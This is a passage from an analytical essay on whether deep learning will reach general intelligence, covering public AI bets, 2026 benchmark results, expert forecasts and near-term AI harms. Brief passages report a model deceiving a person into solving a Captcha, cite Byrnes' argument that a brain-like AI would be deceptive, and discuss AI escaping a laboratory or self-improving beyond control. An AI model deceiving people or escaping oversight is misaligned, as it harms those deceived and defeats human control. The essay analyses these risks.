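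Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander declared victory. By his count, Google's Imagen had passed three prompts, with robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans. His readers disagreed, and he withdrew his claim after Surge AI, a company whose staff label and evaluate data, checked the images and passed only the one with the cat. In the others, the bell looked more like a globe, the basketball was orange, and the robot didn't look much like a farmer.

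Like him, forecasters expected the bet to be won early. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) records that the forecasting site's community gave a 90 percent chance that some model would win during 2023, with Edwin Chen of Surge as judge. None did. A year later, Alexander judged that Google's Imagen 3 got three of the five prompts right, while *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a post by one of his readers, gave it four.

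| Images made | System | Judge | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern | 5 |

GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, passed all five on the first try. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, ruled for Alexander, who announced the result in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* in July 2025. This took much longer than the "few months" he first predicted.

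In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted the result of the bet but disputed Alexander's claim that it was about whether AI would "master image compositionality". He objected that five prompts which had been public for three years could not show mastery, since developers can train a model on them or on thousands like them. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed in all four attempts.

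Memorised prompts cannot be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scene that was not in the bet, a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. Alexander had admitted that GPT-4o got a longer prompt about a fox reading a newspaper wrong. So they agreed that the model handled scenes of moderate complexity and failed on crowded ones. Alexander thinks this limit is like that of human working memory, and that better planning will raise it. Marcus considers it inherent in language models, and he predicted that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

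### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has a larger bet, with Brundage, that ends on the same date. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024, two months after Brundage, a policy researcher, left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027.

The easier tasks include following the plot of an unfamiliar film or novel, learning a new video game within hours, and writing an obituary without inventing anything. Harder tasks are writing legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases and writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. The hardest are writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translating published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. For the proofs, AI must succeed on 20 papers out of 20. A panel of judges will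 decide whether each task is feasible with roughly a million dollars of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Using ten completely separate systems does not count.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to one that Brundage picks. At those odds, Brundage should take the bet only if he is at least 91 percent sure of winning (20 ÷ 22). Marcus asked readers not to infer his confidence from the odds. Both men also promised to donate their sums whoever wins, which lowers the stakes because the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

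The bet is still open. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 percent chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. The design favors him, since AI must do eight of the ten tasks, including at least two of the four that stretch the most gifted humans. An analyst at the market-research firm Forrester complained in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success on eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence. They did not say that failure would be strong evidence against it, and it would not be, because hardly any human could do eight of the ten. A win for Marcus would therefore give premise 2 very little support.

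### Test results in 2026

Recent test scores have risen much faster than most skeptics' language suggested. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best model solved about 5 percent when the set launched in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed 98 percent for its new flagship model in *GPT-6 Astra*, and the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported the score on Epoch's set as 97.6 percent. Epoch had corrected many faulty problems in between and cut the set from 50 to 43, but these changes can explain only a small part of the rise.

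The ARC-AGI tests address Marcus's own complaint more directly, since the ARC Prize Foundation designs them to measure how well a system handles rules it has not seen before. In July 2025 he cited poor scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, as evidence that compositionality remained unsolved. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best model at the time scored half a percent. On 3 September, according to the foundation, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 percent on another harness with features OpenAI designed for managing long inputs. OpenAI advertises the second figure, but the first allows a fairer comparison between models. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, cautioned that Fable 5, a competing model from Anthropic, had no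 published score.

The foundation described Astra as meaningful progress but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", according to ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*. In the same report, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for all of intelligence.

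AI experts have also been surprised. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys them about the future of AI, reported in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Where the skeptics were right

Optimists have also made wrong predictions. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him to bet on it in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, after an entrepreneurR raised the stake to $10 million. No such AI had appeared by that date. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had offered Musk an earlier bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Driverless cars also came years later than their makers had promised, and Marcus had been warning since 2016 about outliers, the rare situations that no training set covers.

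AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five bold forecasts by September 2026. Only one, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, had come true. The misses include Hinton's prediction that radiologists would become obsolete and Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site's anonymous operators choose which predictions to grade, so one in five is not the success rate of optimistic forecasts in general.

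A more careful group did better but still expected progress to be faster than it was. *AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers published in 2025, had AI overtaking human cognitive performance across many tasks by 2027. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the researchers assessed their own forecast in February 2026, found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected, and moved the likely arrival of AGI to between 2029 and 2032. This error favours the skeptics, but two-thirds of a very fast pace is still far from a halt in progress.

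Marcus's criticism looked strongest in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out. In *The Fever Dream of Imminent 'Superintelligence' Is Finally Breaking*, Marcus (2025) recalled that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had implied beforehand that the model might amount to AGI. It disappointed so many people that some called the day "Gary Marcus Day", a phrase Marcus quoted from a journalist. He also reported that GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess. Two months earlier, in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, he had welcomed an Apple study of reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The models broke down on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi when these went beyond what their training had covered, a complaint Marcus had made about his own small networks in 1997. GPT-5 was good evidence that OpenAI had oversold its product,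 but the results from Astra 13 months later undermined it as evidence that deep learning had reached a limit.

The forecast that hallucination would persist has held up longest. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, apparently Marcus himself, wrote that his main claim in 2022 had been that "pure scaling of training data" would not solve hallucination and reasoning, and that this still seemed true. Another reader replied that models now handled all his old examples perfectly well. Both could be right. Models still state falsehoods fluently, but the 2022 claim is hard to test because it covers only "pure" scaling. Companies have long since added other kinds of training and outside tools, so nobody can say how a model made by scaling alone would perform today.

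The debate has since moved to whether general intelligence is already here. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters at Astra's release that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chip-maker Nvidia, posted that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had supplied "no evidence and no definitions". He had given his reasons earlier in the year in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They start from a 2007 definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They argue that people who announce AGI have replaced this definition with test scores or economic value, and that neither shows the robustness in unfamiliar situations that the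 older definition requires.

Marcus's first reaction to Astra, which gleem quoted on a physics forum in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that it looked like a genuine advance. He felt vindicated because he believes it works partly with symbolic models of the world. He has also argued in 2026 that progress is close to its earlier trend. That is a fair answer to anyone who announces a sudden explosion in progress, but Alexander was counting on the trend simply continuing. The argument also fits badly with Marcus's claim in an October 2025 lecture, reported in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, that the scaling trend has begun to fade.

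LeCun's doubts are harder to score because they are about a design, and he seldom names a test that would settle them. But in April 2026 he thought human-level intelligence was more than five years away, even at best. He will have been wrong if a machine reaches it before the spring of 2031.

### How much the failed doubts prove

Suppose someone thinks scaling is equally likely to reach general intelligence or to stall short of it. A new model then passes a test that its predecessor failed. Say the chance of this was 90 percent if scaling will reach general intelligence and 60 percent if it will stall later on. With these invented figures, the probability that scaling succeeds rises modestly, from 50 to 60 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.5).

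The change is larger if the skeptic had given such a system only a 20 percent chance of passing, instead of 60. The probability then rises to 82 percent (0.9 ÷ 1.1). So how much a success weakens a skeptical theory depends on how firmly its supporters had predicted failure. In 2020 Marcus treated GPT-2's mistakes as experimental evidence against learning from data alone. If those mistakes were strong evidence for his theory, then later successes on the same kinds of question have to count against it, except for whatever share of them comes from training on the published examples.

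It would also be wrong to repeat that update each time models pass another test. Most of the successes come from the same growth in computing power and data, so a dozen of them are much weaker evidence than a dozen independent results would be. The record does weaken one form of argument, in which someone finds a task that current models fail, names a faculty they must lack, and concludes that larger models will fail too. After the trophies, the five pictures and ARC-AGI-3, the next argument of that form deserves little confidence. Premise 2 could still be true. Every named failure might disappear within three years while new ones keep appearing on slightly harder tasks, and models could then go a long time without the reliability that most definitions of AGI require.

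A skeptic who wants the doubt to be testable has to commit to a specific prediction in advance. "Counterexamples will be easy to find" is too loose, because a determined critic can nearly always find one, and Alexander turned down the GPT-4 bet for that reason. A better prediction would specify the kind of task, with the actual questions kept secret until the test. For example, a skeptic might predict that at the end of 2028 the best model will draw fewer than 60 out of 100 new scenes correctly on the first attempt, and that ordinary teenagers could describe the errors in the rest. The skeptic would also have to specify whether the model may run code or call other programs, since otherwise either side could claim that the result supports its theory.

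*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) shows how precise such a wager can be. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that real output per person in the United States will grow by at least 15 percent within a single year, measured from its previous peak, by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and a partner staked $240,000 that it will not. At those odds, the bet is worth making for the first group if they are more than 20 percent confident. The bet can be settled without agreeing on what intelligence is. But it tests only AI's economic effects, so Moll could win even in a world that has general intelligence, if factories, laws or habits change too slowly for the economy to grow that fast. To test premise 2, a skeptic would have to name an ability that general intelligence requires, predict that deep learning will still lack it on a certain date, and agree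 beforehand to drop the premise if the prediction fails.

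## General intelligence arriving later or by another method

Stuart Russell, whose example of a runaway climate-control system Mitchell thought implausible, agrees with the skeptics about scaling. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he judged that more data and computing power were unlikely to produce AGI by themselves. He cited LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away, and said that nobody had the beginning of an idea how a language model could do something similar. He listed three missing breakthroughs: a design that reliably gives a system a consistent model of the world, a way to build up knowledge and discoveries over time, and a way to plan over long periods.

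Russell nevertheless rejects premise 3, that no other method will produce general intelligence within the period that matters. Many research groups were trying to overcome these weaknesses, and he thought it very hard to predict when they would succeed. One weakness he described to senators was that a language model could not deliberate for long before answering, because its input passed through a fixed number of layers. Within two years companies were selling reasoning models, which partly get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps.

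Russell also reminded the senators of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, who in a speech on 11 September 1933 dismissed the idea of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read about the speech the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists took nine more years to make one work, so the example shows only that the idea came suddenly.

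### Preparing for a distant danger

In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed leading AI researchers and found that most of them thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. He took their answers as a reason not to see it as a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied that a researcher could give such an answer and still want work on the danger to begin now. Russell has since compared superintelligence to a large asteroid that will hit the Earth in several decades, arguing that nobody would wait until the final year to work on deflecting it. In his testimony he imagined aliens emailing to say they will arrive in 50 years, and humanity replying that it is out of the office.

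Work on making general intelligence safe can wait only if it can still be finished before general intelligence arrives, and nobody knows how long either will take. Russell thinks it is better to risk wasting some effort by preparing too early than to prepare too late, which could be fatal.

These comparisons make the problem look easier than it is. Engineers can measure the mass and orbit of an asteroid they need to deflect, but nobody knows the design of the first generally intelligent machine. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer a comparison with the Industrial Revolution. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that people at its start could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

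So the preparation argument also depends on there being work that will be useful whatever the design. Russell's testimony contains a few candidates, including a proposal that regulators remove from the market any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers. Such a rule applies equally to a language model and to a system nobody has invented yet. But he admitted that nobody can yet define the class of systems whose further development could lead to an existential risk. Lawmakers can therefore ban dangerous behaviour in advance much more easily than they can ban the research that leads to it.

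### Why experts' sense of distance is a poor warning

Yudkowsky (2017), in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, argued that people who wait for a clear sign that general intelligence is near will not get one. He began with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for students sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

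Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can all leave without embarrassment. He expects AI to produce only ambiguous signs, like the smoke, and nothing that works like the alarm. When AlphaGo beat the best human Go players, observers could take it as a sign of approaching general intelligence or as proof that Go was easier than they had thought.

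Yudkowsky also argued that experts' sense of how far off a technology is provides only weak evidence of when it will arrive. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he ran the first reactor. An expert who cannot see how to do something feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or 50. Most experts also know less than the leading group, and they judge the difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks about five years earlier.

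Yudkowsky chose these cases because of how they turned out, and he acknowledged that people had also said "fifty years" and been right. The cases give reason to distrust a feeling that the technology is far off, but not to think that it is close.

He had more direct evidence from a conference, where most of a panel of famous researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two answers. One was a robot that could put away clean dishes without breaking them. The other was a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50 to 60 percent. Within a few months, a paper reported about 70 percent, which was still below the predicted limit but much closer to it.

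A reader of the essay compared the situation to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. The expected wait is 20 rolls before every roll, including the one that produces the 1. If a missing idea has a 5 percent chance of turning up each year, a well-informed expert would expect to wait 20 years, and would say so every year until the idea arrived. Yet the chance of it arriving within the next five years would always be about 23 percent (1 − 0.95⁵).

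Yudkowsky's argument is more troubling if the skeptics of deep learning are right. If scaling is enough, researchers can extrapolate from a trend and outsiders can watch companies spend more each year, but there may be no such trend to follow if general intelligence depends on an idea that nobody has had.

His forecast is partly out of date. He expected people to avoid calling AGI imminent until very near the end, for fear of looking foolish, but OpenAI's Brockman and Nvidia's Huang have already announced its arrival. Marcus disputes this, so there is still no signal that everybody accepts.

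### Steven Byrnes and the brain-like method

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain, thinks language models will never reach superintelligence, whatever training or tools developers add. This view makes him more frightened of AI. He says language models lack, for example, the ability to write a business plan, found a company and build it up to a billion dollars a year in revenue without any human help. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he estimated that more than 95 percent of people working on AI alignment, safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence.

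Byrnes expects another method to succeed because the human brain already does. Evolution produced one basic brain design, whose instructions fit in a rather small genome. People used that same design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection with survival on the savannah. He thinks that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and that somebody will probably work it out in 5 to 25 years.

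He then makes three guesses about what would follow:

- **Computing power:** A brain-like system could reach human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, with less than a thousandth of the computation that went into training GPT-4.
- **Research:** Once the method did anything impressive, developers would need only about 0 to 30 person-years of further work to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027* assumed millions.
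- **Time:** The method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years at most, and possibly in a single training run.

The second guess depends on a difference in how the systems learn. Language models imitate human text, which gives them useful abilities early but makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people know. A brain-like system would have to build up its understanding from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks that reaching human level is most of the difficulty, and that a system that could get that far could easily go further. Until it reached human level, language models would be better at everything it could do, so few people would pay attention to it.

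If he is right, much current safety work is aimed at the wrong systems. Governments could watch every giant data centre and still miss the danger, because tens of thousands of groups could train such a system. Researchers would not have years to test weaker versions in public use, because companies would probably not deploy any. He also doesn't expect the new systems to help much with alignment, since any system good enough to help could more easily invent superintelligence. In the sequel he argues that, without some conceptual breakthrough, such an AI would be deceptive and would not care whether anyone lived or died. In the formula given earlier, his doubt about language models lowers P(G) for the next few years but raises P(C|G).

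### How well his steps hold up

Byrnes does not argue for the first step of his argument, that language models will fall short, and thought the world would find out "quite soon" whether they do. The models' successes in 2026 count against his view and those of other skeptics, though no model has yet built a billion-dollar company alone, as in his example.

The brain proves that a very capable learning system can exist, but not that its algorithm is simple or that anyone will find it soon. One reader disagreed with Byrnes and thought that a failure of language models would be a "big sigh of relief". Neuroscience is an old field that has not found the core algorithm, if there is one, and the success of language models is the main reason anybody expects AGI within a few years. If they fail, this reader saw no compelling reason to expect something much better within five or ten years. The most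 detailed reply to Byrnes put the chance of AGI within a decade at about 20 percent if current progress fizzles, which would relieve some people and alarm others.

Another reader questioned whether there was a secret to find. Several newer network designs perform about as well as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but none clearly beats it. This suggests that design matters less than scale, and neural networks may already have captured much of what the cortex does.

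The claim about computing power is the most speculative. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objects that stories of sudden takeoff neglect the physics of computation and the engineering limits that follow from it. But Byrnes's conclusion does not depend on his exact figure. The detailed reply estimated that a training run using as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime, about 3 × 10²³ operations, cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. At that price, Byrnes's figure of a thousandth of GPT-4's computation, or 2 × 10²² operations, would cost about $13,000. Even if the true requirement were 100 times higher, the run would cost $1.3 million, which thousands of companies could pay.

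A better objection is that the version needing little computing power would not come first. Early versions of a method are usually inefficient, and somebody with a huge cluster of chips could make an inefficient version work. According to the detailed reply, such a system would probably automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers might also combine the new method with language models, and its effects would then add to a trend that people were already watching.

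The guess about research time has a similar weakness. Evolution improves brains in small steps, and each step normally has to be useful by itself. If human intelligence depends on 20 innovations, researchers might find a few of them, build something moderately clever and then spend years finding the rest. Byrnes answered that a partly finished brain would do nothing that language models couldn't, so it would not attract attention. Another reader added that someone copying a modern steam engine part by part may get nothing useful until the last part is in place.

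The history of games is mixed evidence. AlphaZero's rise looks abrupt, but chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. The detailed reply estimated that a Go program needs 30 to 300 times more computing power to go from skilled human level to strongly superhuman. A company with spare data centres could supply that quickly, but a small team with a few graphics cards could not.

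Byrnes needs nearly all of these steps for his most frightening conclusion, a superintelligence that appears without warning in a world much like today's. A more modest conclusion depends on fewer of them. Policies and safety tests designed for language models might fit the new method badly even if it required a data centre and took five years to mature.

### The benefits of delay

Time to prepare is useful even when nobody knows what kind of AI is coming. Over 20 years, governments could train inspectors and agree on how to share information about accidents, and companies could fix weaknesses in their computer systems that a hostile AI might exploit. Researchers could also use language models as tools, though Byrnes expects them to help only in the way other software does.

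Acting early can also do harm. Byrnes, who wants more preparation, gives an example. He complains that public campaigns against AI attack language models specifically, which suits researchers who hope to replace them with something more powerful. These researchers can say they dislike language models too, and they often describe their own work in terms of safety. Byrnes has made the same complaint about how LeCun's design is described. A law that restricted only large language models could push money and talent towards the method he fears most.

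Narayanan and Kapoor's more general case for calm does not depend on AI reaching a limit. They think AI will change the world profoundly, as electricity did, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a lecture for the World Bank, Narayanan divides the process into four stages, in which researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start to use them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit. He gives the example of factory owners, who had to redesign their buildings and working practices before electric motors brought much benefit. Prospect summarises similar evidence from hospitals, where AI tools for predicting sepsis often failed in real use.

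Narayanan and Kapoor give evidence that people are slow to adopt AI. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT's users were using them on any given day. In an American survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 percent between 2023 and 2024. But they also report that use of reasoning models rose sharply when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. A product update removed that barrier almost at once, but the barriers posed by hospital liability or air traffic control are unlikely to be removed so quickly.

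They say that disappointment with GPT-5 should not persuade anyone of their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities improve rapidly. Their case is therefore more robust than most skeptics' arguments, since a new model passing a famous test does not weaken it. They recommend resilience, meaning institutions that can absorb and respond to harms nobody can predict. A sympathetic review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, notes that their argument does not count against laws on harms that generative AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

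Byrnes replies that general intelligence would not need most of this adaptation. A person can learn to pilot a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone redesigning the human brain, and a generally intelligent machine could similarly learn a new job by itself. This is a good answer to the claim that engineers must adapt AI to each industry, but it doesn't remove the other barriers. Even a brilliant newcomer needs a licence to practise medicine, and greater intelligence can't shorten a ten-year clinical trial to a week.

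Other critics dispute the word "normal". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) stresses that superintelligent AI may bring tremendous changes, and says that work on governance and alignment is urgent. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* makes a similar point by comparing AI with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscles, people could still earn a living with their brains, but it is unclear what they would do if machines replaced those too. Both objections concern the size of the change, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept much of them without giving up their claim about its speed.

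Slow adoption is a weaker defence against loss of control. A hospital's caution delays the benefits of AI, but it would not stop a system that escaped from a laboratory during testing. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but Byrnes's scenario is dangerous because it does not require deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their arguments about safety are largely separate from those about the economy. For safety, they rely on the claim that people can control AI systems without first aligning them, and that this is not especially hard.

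Scott Alexander's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor focused on recursive self-improvement. They answered that an AI system cannot overcome obstacles in the outside world by improving its own design, but conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement is achieved. Their framework is therefore strongest for the years in which people can still watch AI spread and correct mistakes, and of little help afterward. They accept this limit because they expect people to be better able to prepare by then.

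### Time and warning

Skeptics who expect general intelligence to arrive late usually also assume that people will see it coming, and this is where they differ most from Byrnes. General intelligence could take a long time to arrive and still come with little warning.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making general intelligence safe requires eight years of general work, such as securing computers and building institutions, and four years of work specific to the method used. The general work can begin today, but the specific work can begin only when people recognise which method will succeed. If language models reach general intelligence in six years, researchers can finish the specific work in time because they already know the method, but the general work will be two years short.

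Now suppose that the skeptics are right and a different method succeeds in 25 years. If people recognise it five years beforehand, the delay will have given them enough time to finish both kinds of work. If they recognise it only two years beforehand, the general work will have been ready for 17 years when the method succeeds, but the specific work will be half done, and the extra 19 years will not have helped with it.

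The failures of language models are evidence about how long general intelligence will take to arrive, but not about how early anyone will recognise the method that produces it. A skeptic who wants to reassure people about a new method has to argue separately that it will develop slowly and in public, as language models did.

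## Harm from AI that is not generally intelligent

A long wait for general intelligence is little comfort if existing kinds of AI can already do enormous damage. Premise 1 rules this out by holding that only a generally intelligent AI could cause a catastrophe. Marcus rejected that premise in his March 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*. His argument against it would still hold even if he were right about every limit of deep learning.

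### Mediocre AI with access

Marcus called the danger from mediocre AI "MAI risk" to distinguish it from AGI risk. He thought power and access mattered more than intelligence, because people of fairly ordinary intelligence have caused all kinds of trouble throughout history. An unreliable model could therefore do serious harm without becoming more intelligent, if companies gave it enough users and access to the outside world.

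He gave recent examples of growing access. A start-up called Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software, although such models still made things up. OpenAI had also observed a model tricking a person into solving a Captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

Marcus's example of a fool with the nuclear codes shows that destroying the world can take almost no intelligence. But it assumes the fool already has access to the weapons. He is dangerous because thousands of skilled people built them and somebody let him have the codes. People in charge could give an AI system similar access, which requires only bad judgement and is the danger Marcus had in mind. The system and its users could also break in, but that requires skill, so the chance of it depends on how capable the system is. Intelligence and access are therefore less separate than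 the example suggests.

### From phishing to nuclear war

The essay describes a chain of events that begins with fraud and propaganda and ends in mass death from nuclear war or a pandemic. Marcus supports some of the steps much better than others.

He supports the claim about fraud with Europol's report, which explains that language models could aid fraud because they can reproduce patterns in language, including a particular person's style, quickly and in bulk. The evidence about terrorism is weaker. Europol thought that language models might help terrorists gather information about financing and anonymous file sharing, which is much less help than they would need to build a weapon.

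Marcus asserted the rest of the chain in one sentence. He did not explain why a government would respond to terrorism with nuclear weapons, or where terrorists would get a pathogen worse than covid-19, though these links are possible.

He wrote that nobody had any idea how likely such events were and that his 1 percent figure was just a thought experiment. He insisted only that the probability was above zero. That is a weak claim, because a long chain of events can be possible but very unlikely. If this chain had four links and each had a one-in-five chance of following from the last, its probability would be 0.16 percent (0.2⁴). Other routes to disaster would add to that, and even 0.16 percent is a lot for a nuclear war. Still, the essay shows only that premise 1 is not strictly true, not that P(C|not G), the risk of catastrophe without general intelligence, is large.

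### Too shallow to be dangerous?

One objection to holding both of Marcus's views is that a system too shallow to matter cannot also be useful enough to be dangerous. Marcus has spent years describing language models as shallow systems that do not understand what they write, and a model that mistakes grape juice for poison would be a poor assistant to a terrorist.

Marcus claimed that language models were too shallow to lead to general intelligence, not that they were too shallow to matter. This only partly answers the objection, because some of the harms he fears would require a great deal of competence.

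An AI system's unreliability offers people little protection from misuse when attempts take little money or effort and a success is easy to recognise. A fraudster who sends a million messages and fools one reader in 10,000 still finds 100 victims, and the 999,900 failures cost almost nothing. Unreliability does protect people when attempts take a lot of money or effort and errors are hard to notice. If an attack requires 20 correct steps, the model gets each one right 90 percent of the time, and nobody catches its mistakes, the attack will succeed only 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰).

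In other cases, AI causes harm by making a mistake. A chatbot may give a sick person bad advice, a hiring program may reject good applicants because of bias in old records, or a military system may mistake a bus for a tank. Someone who thinks deep learning is unreliable should expect more of these accidents, so here Marcus's two views support each other.

The objection applies strongly to fears of new biological weapons or of intrusions into well-defended networks, because both require many correct decisions in a row. A skeptic has to accept either that the models are becoming competent in those fields or that the danger is small. The skeptic can consistently say that the competence is narrow, since a program could be excellent at finding flaws in software and still misunderstand a simple story. But then the skeptic can no longer treat the models' lack of common sense as a limit on the damage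 they can do.

Spam and propaganda take little competence to produce, and people made both long before language models existed, so concern about AI here should depend on how much it adds to them.

### Misinformation in elections

AI appears to have added very little to misinformation in the 2024 elections. Kapoor and Narayanan examined all 78 uses of AI that *WIRED* had recorded in that year's elections around the world and found that 39 involved no intent to deceive (*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Knight First Amendment Institute). For example, one candidate who had lost his voice openly used a cloned version of it to talk to voters.

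For each of the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, by hiring a voice actor or a video editor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. They also cited a count by the News Literacy Project, in which "cheap fakes" made without AI were seven times as common as AI fakes in the American election. One cheap fake from India cut the word "not" from an opposition leader's prediction that his opponent would not win.

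The best-known AI fake of the year was a recorded call in President Biden's voice that discouraged people from voting in the New Hampshire primary. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic* reports that the call reached up to 20,000 voters. It also reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research body, found no significant evidence that AI had changed results in Britain, France, the wider European elections or the United States.

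These studies have gaps. A database of known cases leaves out undetected deception, and machine-written text is especially hard to detect. Kapoor and Narayanan also set aside four cases in which fraudsters used fake videos of politicians to steal money, because they regard scams as a separate problem. Scams were one of Marcus's main worries, so the finding does not address that part of his warning.

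*Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the research on AI and elections, lists Marcus among people who had warned about growing quantities of misinformation. It argues that cheaper production matters little because misinformation has always been plentiful. A false story has no effect until somebody sees it, and voters already see more political messages than they can take in. People who seek out false stories mostly agree with them already. Persuasion is difficult even with plenty of money. In one field experiment, researchers exposed about 1.7 million persuadable voters to an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect.

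None of these explanations depends on the models being shallow. Even a perfectly intelligent author of fake news would face the same competition for attention. The elections of 2024 therefore count against Marcus's warning about misinformation without supporting his view of the technology.

AI then became far more common in campaigns. In October, The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project had identified 220 AI-made advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. The estimate later rose to at least $187 million. More than 90 percent of this money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists told KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that the advertisements had not swayed voters. The losses are weak evidence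 for this, since nobody knows how the candidates would have done without the advertisements. Many of the advertisements were also too absurd to deceive anyone, such as one that showed left-wing politicians hidden inside a Trojan horse.

An Iranian operation that OpenAI stopped that autumn was more sophisticated. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write almost 100 false news stories for small and medium-sized outlets. Some legitimate outlets published the stories, which helped the operators reach an audience because those outlets already had readers. This approach also required better writing than spam does.

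### Persuasion in conversation

Unlike an advertisement, a chatbot can answer a voter's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

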